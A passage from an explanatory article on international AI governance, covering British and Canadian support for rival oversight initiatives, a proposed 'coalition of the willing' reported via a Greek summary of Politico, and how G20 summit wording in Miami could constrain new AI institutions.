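Britain and Canada may have good tactical reasons for backing different projects. Canada can build support among countries that already want strong oversight, while Britain works on those that don't. But four similar initiatives could produce four sets of definitions, so an incident that a company must report under one might not count under another. The two governments could coordinate through the October partnership, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

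Burnham also faces a difficult negotiation. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news site's summary of a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which it may become if the whole G20 won't agree. A smaller coalition could still set useful standards, but without either the United States or China it would have the same gap as the Call.

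As of 5 December, the American-hosted G20 leaders' summit in Miami was due later that month. The G20 can't bind its members, but Stan argues that its agreed wording influences what national regulators believe they are free to do. If the leaders accept a sentence opposing new AI institutions, Burnham will have to start his presidency by working around it. If they say nothing about institutions, he will have more room, and Canada could raise Carney's board again in 2027, when a more sympathetic country is chair.
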